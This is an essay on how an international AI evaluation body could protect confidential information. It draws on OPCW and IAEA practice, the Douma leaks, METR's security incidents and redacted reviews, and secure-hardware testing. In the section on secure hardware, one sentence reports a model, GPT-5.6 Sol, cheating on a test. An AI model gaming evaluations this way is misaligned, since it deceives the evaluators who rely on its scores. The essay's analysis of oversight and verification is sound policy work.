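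If someone leaks confidential information, the OPCW's Director-General has to investigate and can discipline the person responsible. International officials normally have legal immunity for what they do in their jobs, but the Director-General can waive it after a serious breach. The OPCW is not liable for leaks by its staff. A dispute between a state and the organization over a breach goes to the Confidentiality Commission, which has 20 members, four from each of five regions. The Commission doesn't appear to have had to settle such a dispute so far.

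Developers would surely dislike the rule on liability, but changing it would achieve little because a body with an annual budget of $18 million could never compensate a company for the loss of a model that cost billions to develop. It would be more useful to agree in advance that the body will waive the immunity of anyone who steals or sells a secret, so that a national court can try that person. The agreement should exempt staff who report a danger in good faith to an authorized overseer.

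### How the IAEA's rules differ

The IAEA's standard safeguards agreement is stricter about who may see information. The agency can share what it learns only with its Board of Governors and staff who need it for their work. It can publish summaries of a state's nuclear material, but only if the Board decides to and the state agrees. If a plant's design is especially sensitive, the state can ask inspectors to study the design documents on its premises, provided the documents remain available for further study. The Additional Protocol also requires a "stringent regime" to protect commercial and technical secrets, and the Board reviews this regime periodically.

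OPCW members routinely receive one another's declarations, so a suspicious government can examine them itself. IAEA members mostly have to trust the secretariat's assessment of what other members declare. An AI body would have to follow the IAEA's approach and keep details of training methods within its secretariat, since a document sent to every member would also reach the governments of the developer's foreign competitors. It could share incident reports and test scores with all members, as the OPCW does with declarations.

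The IAEA restricts its regular reports on Iran, but news agencies often quote them on the day governments receive them. These leaks help the public follow the dispute over Iran's nuclear program, and they have probably done little harm because the reports contain few technical secrets. An AI body should assume that any report it sends to all its members will become public the same day.

### The 2018 attempt to hack the OPCW

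On 13 April 2018, Dutch military intelligence caught four officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, beside the OPCW's headquarters. The men had parked a rented car at the hotel next door, with equipment in the boot for breaking into the OPCW's Wi-Fi network. The Netherlands expelled them that day and made the case public in October. Dutch officials said the men had also planned to go to Spiez in Switzerland, which has one of the OPCW's designated laboratories. Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, called the visit to The Hague a routine trip.

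The day before the arrests, the OPCW had confirmed Britain's identification of the nerve agent used in Salisbury against Sergei Skripal, a former Russian double agent. It was also about to investigate an attack in the Syrian town of Douma. Russia had a strong interest in both cases. It was also an OPCW member, so the intruders worked for one of the governments the organization serves.

The attack failed mainly because Dutch and British intelligence services were watching. The OPCW's separate network would have limited the damage, but the Wi-Fi could still have given the officers staff passwords and some idea of who was analysing what. An international AI body would face the same kind of attacker and could not afford a counter-intelligence service of its own. It should therefore choose a host country that has a good one, though the host's intelligence services would then be well placed to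 spy on the body too.

### The leaks over Douma

The OPCW had more trouble with its own inspectors. On 7 April 2018 an attack killed dozens of people in Douma, near Damascus. In March 2019 the OPCW's fact-finding mission reported reasonable grounds to believe that someone had used a toxic chemical, probably chlorine gas, as a weapon. The gas had probably come from two cylinders found at the scene. The mission had no mandate to say who was responsible.

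Two months later, an internal engineering assessment by Ian Henderson, an experienced inspector, appeared online. Henderson had concluded that both cylinders were more likely placed by hand than dropped from an aircraft, which would suggest that someone had staged the attack to incriminate the Syrian government. Emails leaked later in 2019 showed that another inspector, the chemist Brendan Whelan, had complained in June 2018 that an edited draft of the interim report overstated the evidence for chlorine. The laboratories had found only traces of chlorinated compounds, some of which can come from household bleach. Toxicologists consulted that month had also doubted that the victims' symptoms fitted chlorine. Both men argued that managers had left contrary evidence out of the final report and sidelined people who had worked on the case in Syria.

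In February 2020 the OPCW published the results of an inquiry by outside investigators, who found that both men had breached their duty of confidentiality. Henderson had already told a meeting of Security Council members that he had been part of the Douma team, but the OPCW said he had not been a member of the fact-finding mission and had worked with incomplete information. It said Whelan had left before most of the analysis took place. Fernando Arias, the Director-General, said they were not whistle-blowers but people who could not accept that the evidence didn't support their views.

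A separate OPCW team, which did have a mandate to identify attackers, reported in January 2023. It found reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped both cylinders, killing 43 people whom the team could name. The team had considered and rejected the possibility that someone had staged the attack. Syria and Russia rejected its findings.

The later investigation was more thorough, and Henderson was probably wrong about the cylinders. But the OPCW handled the disagreement badly. Henderson's assessment went beyond the first mission's mandate, so the OPCW said to submit it to the team that would identify the attackers. As a result, the public learned of it from a leak, and Russia could present it as something the OPCW had hidden. Publishing an annex with Henderson's calculations and the mission's reasons for rejecting them would probably have done much less harm.

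An AI body could give every evaluator the right to attach a signed dissent to a report. The company could ask to have a trade secret removed from the dissent, but nobody should be able to conceal that an evaluator disagreed.

### METR's security incidents

AI evaluators have already come close to disclosing confidential information. In February, METR (2026) described rules that resemble the OPCW's in several ways. METR sorts information into six confidentiality levels, and only the researchers evaluating an unreleased model can see its output. Staff call such a model by an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", even when everyone in the conversation knows which model it is. New employees practise answering awkward questions. In its policy, METR also warns that saying "we don't have access to that one" can reveal information by exclusion, and that the screen outside a meeting room may display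 a sensitive meeting title.

A month later, an attacker got in through a computer outside this system. METR (2026) explained in August that one of its researchers was running AI agents on a personal cloud server, using an app that AI had largely written. A flaw in the app silently switched off the login. The attacker asked an agent for its key to public models, received it, and used about $600,000 worth of credits over three weeks. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits* notes that METR had no direct loss because the developer had supplied the credits for free. METR was slow to notice partly because its evaluations already use so much computing.

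In May, hackers who seemed to be after money, and perhaps access to frontier models, used AI agents to probe METR's public servers. They also tried to trick staff into giving up their passwords. At about the same time, a bug in METR's public transcript viewer exposed a database of unpublished results, where METR had mistakenly stored some output from sensitive models. An independent researcher found and reported the bug, and METR paid a reward. The hackers had tried the same entry point in passing, but METR has no sign that they discovered the flaw.

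Both incidents began with honest mistakes, which a secrecy agreement would not have prevented. METR has since hired a security lead and plans to add a full-time security engineer. Two security positions are a lot for an organization of about 35 people, and an international body would also have to defend itself against governments. Such a body should hire its first security staff before it asks a developer for confidential information.

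### Who could redact what

Companies have had some power to remove information from most of METR's recent assessments, but how much readers learn about this has varied. For its October 2025 review, METR saw Anthropic's risk report with and without redactions. It judged that the redactions were justified on balance and that the public version marked them accurately. In March 2026, METR reviewed a report on Claude Opus 4.6 from which Anthropic had removed five passages (METR 2026). A footnote explained each removal, and METR assessed whether the reason was good.

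The review of Anthropic's February risk report was less transparent, although it had no marked redactions. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* relied heavily on evidence that Anthropic had not published, and METR did not review whether Anthropic was justified in leaving it out. Readers could see that METR had more information than they did, but could not tell whether that information should have been published.

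Companies had even more freedom in METR's pilot study of the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. They could redact material or drop out without any announcement, and METR would tell readers about a redaction only if it considered the redaction highly relevant. *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, except where noted, nothing the companies redacted was important to its conclusions. The right to leave quietly probably helped persuade four competitors to take part, but it also means a published study might include only the companies that were happy with their results.

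Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI for the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and the company could redact non-public information from their findings. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* says the investigation did not cover earlier episodes during training, the later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure or the company's response. Readers can miss as much information because of a narrow scope as because of redactions, and they are less likely to notice.

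The disputes of autumn 2026 were about what "independent" publication means. Anthropic had promised not to edit what embedded evaluators published, but EconoTimes reported that the company could still require redactions. 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, emphasized that Anthropic had no veto over publication of METR's risk analysis. Both accounts can be true if the company can limit which evidence the evaluators publish but not what they conclude. Kalkar and colleagues warn that tensions over publication already threaten the evaluators' independence.

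METR's November report on Anthropic shows how this division works. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time people to the work for eleven weeks. It took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Anthropic said the material it had cut could help other companies develop AI faster. That is a respectable reason, since a faster race could make everyone less safe, but a company trying to protect its lead would also give it.

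Outsiders can check only part of METR's estimate that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the benchmark figures give anything from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on the method, and 1.4 when other developers' models are included. This range is too wide to confirm the estimate, and METR based its judgement partly on redacted data. EconoTimes quotes Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, as saying that repeatable tests matter alongside access, but outsiders can't repeat an analysis that depends on data they can't see.

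Even so, METR was right to accept these terms, because the study probably would not have happened without them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, would have liked fewer redactions but accepts them as a condition of the investigation, and wants Congress to obtain the full report. An international body should go further than METR could, and accept redactions only if someone other than the company and the original evaluators can read the redacted evidence and say publicly whether it supports the conclusion.

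### Testing on the developer's premises

The simplest way to protect a company's confidential material is to keep it on the company's premises. Brundage and colleagues suggest that companies could show the most sensitive material to only some of the auditors, on site and under a strict non-disclosure agreement. If material is too sensitive even for that, an AI system could read it and summarize it for the auditors. Kalkar and colleagues mention "data vaults", controlled environments that restrict what users can copy or keep.

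Keeping evaluation logs on the company's computers protects the company's information better than it meets the evaluators' needs. Company staff might record the private test questions. Evaluators who can't take the logs with them also can't prove later what they saw, and a second laboratory can't check the result. The company could keep a sealed copy of the logs that it may not alter or delete, much as a state keeps sensitive nuclear designs available for the IAEA. If an AI summarizes the logs, someone has to check that it left nothing out, and the best available summarizer may be the company's own model.

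### Secure hardware

A more ambitious idea is to let a computer see both sides' secrets while neither side sees the other's. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe how this could work with a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a chip that runs only approved code. A test might go as follows:

1. The developer computes a short digital fingerprint of the model. Changing even one weight would change the fingerprint.
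2. Both sides inspect the test program and approve it. The evaluators encrypt their questions so that only the protected part of the chip can read them.
3. The chip loads the model, checks its fingerprint, runs the test and deletes the working data.
4. It releases a score and a signed statement of which program and which model it ran.
5. The evaluators later check that the released model has the same fingerprint.

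The score gives away very little about the model. If a test has 119 tasks, there are 120 possible scores, so one score carries

log₂(120) ≈ 6.9 bits of information.

A model with a trillion weights of eight bits each contains 8 trillion bits, so nobody could smuggle it out in a score. But evaluators usually want much more than a score. With only a score, they couldn't read the transcripts to see whether the model had cheated, as GPT-5.6 Sol did, or change their prompts halfway through to draw out more of its ability. Releasing the transcripts would solve this, but they might contain dangerous biological detail, and competitors with enough of them could train an imitation.

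The United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on a similar problem from 1996 to 2002. They wanted the IAEA to confirm that a sealed container held weapons plutonium without learning anything about the weapon's design. Their prototype measured the radiation behind an "information barrier" and showed only a red or green light. It was hard for either side to trust a device the other had built, because the host might have rigged it or the inspectors might have made it leak design information. The two countries never put the system into use.

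AI hardware has the same weakness. Scher and Thiergart expected basic versions soon but doubted that existing chips could withstand a well-equipped state. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) considers six ways for states to check one another's large-scale use of AI. Three use hardware: security features in the chips, taps on the connections between them, and sensors such as power meters. The other three rely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff and national intelligence. Baker and colleagues think states will probably be able to circumvent the hardware methods until research progresses substantially, while the methods that rely on people could provide some assurance with little preparation.

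Even if secure hardware worked perfectly, it would show only that a particular model got a particular score on a particular test, not that the test measured the right danger or that the company had no more powerful model elsewhere. For the next few years, an international body should use secure hardware for simple, repeated tests of finished models and send people for everything else.

### Different reports for different readers

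Kalkar and colleagues propose five tiers of reporting, based on what each audience needs. The company and the body that supervises evaluators get the full report, as does a regulator or court if the company has to correct something. Anyone settling a dispute gets the relevant parts. When a test uses information from both a developer and a business that uses its model, each gets the findings about its own system without the other's secrets. Standards bodies and policymakers get combined, anonymized results from many evaluations. The public gets a short statement of what the evaluators tested, the overall result and its limitations.

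For an international body, it is hard to decide who belongs in the top tier. Suppose that each person who knows a secret has a 0.5% chance of leaking it in a given year, and that these chances are independent. If n people know it, then

P(leak within a year) = 1 − 0.995ⁿ

| Who knows the secret | Number of people | Chance of a leak within a year |
|---|---|---|
| One evaluation team | 5 | 2.5% |
| The team and a review panel of five | 10 | 4.9% |
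| All the evaluators in the base case | 36 | 17% |
| The team and three officials from each of 35 governments | 110 | 42% |

The 0.5% is a guess, and the formula leaves out hackers, who can steal a file however few people have read it. Still, based on this rough estimate, a small panel from different countries seems a reasonable compromise. The panel could read everything, including the redacted evidence, at a modest extra risk, then state publicly whether each redaction was justified and whether the conclusion holds. Giving the full report to every government on a board like the IAEA's would be far riskier, and those governments would still have to rely on their own experts to interpret it.

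A panel wouldn't satisfy everyone. Governments without a member on it would still have to trust strangers, and would have to trust ten instead of five. Rotating the seats would help somewhat, but each new member would add to the number of people who know the old secrets.

### Whether states would share classified tests

Governments hold some of the best tests. In 2024 the US nuclear weapons agency began testing whether Anthropic's Claude might reveal information useful for building a nuclear bomb. The agency had to be involved because only people with the right security clearance could judge the answers. US law tightly restricts sharing such information with foreigners, with exceptions for close allies such as Britain. Secret tests in biology or hacking may also reveal what a government's spies know about an enemy, or which software weaknesses the government itself exploits.

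States are very unlikely to give classified test methods to a body with staff from dozens of countries. When Libya gave up its nuclear weapons programme, for example, its bomb designs went to the United States under IAEA seal in 2004, not to the agency's multinational offices in Vienna. The IAEA could confirm that the documents existed and were secure without letting most of its staff read them.

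A government could run its secret test itself and report the result to the international body, but few rivals would believe an American finding that a Chinese model was dangerous, or the reverse. The result would be more convincing if two rival states tested the same model separately and reached the same conclusion. They wouldn't need to show each other their test questions, but both would need access to the model, which the developer's government might refuse.

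Unclassified substitutes seem more practical. The body could write its own tests of related but harmless knowledge and run them on, say, ten models that anyone can download. A government with a classified test would run it on the same models and disclose only whether the two tests ranked them in roughly the same order. If several governments reported that they did, the body could use its own test with some confidence. Otherwise, it would at least know not to clear a model based on that test, even though nobody could tell it why the rankings differed.
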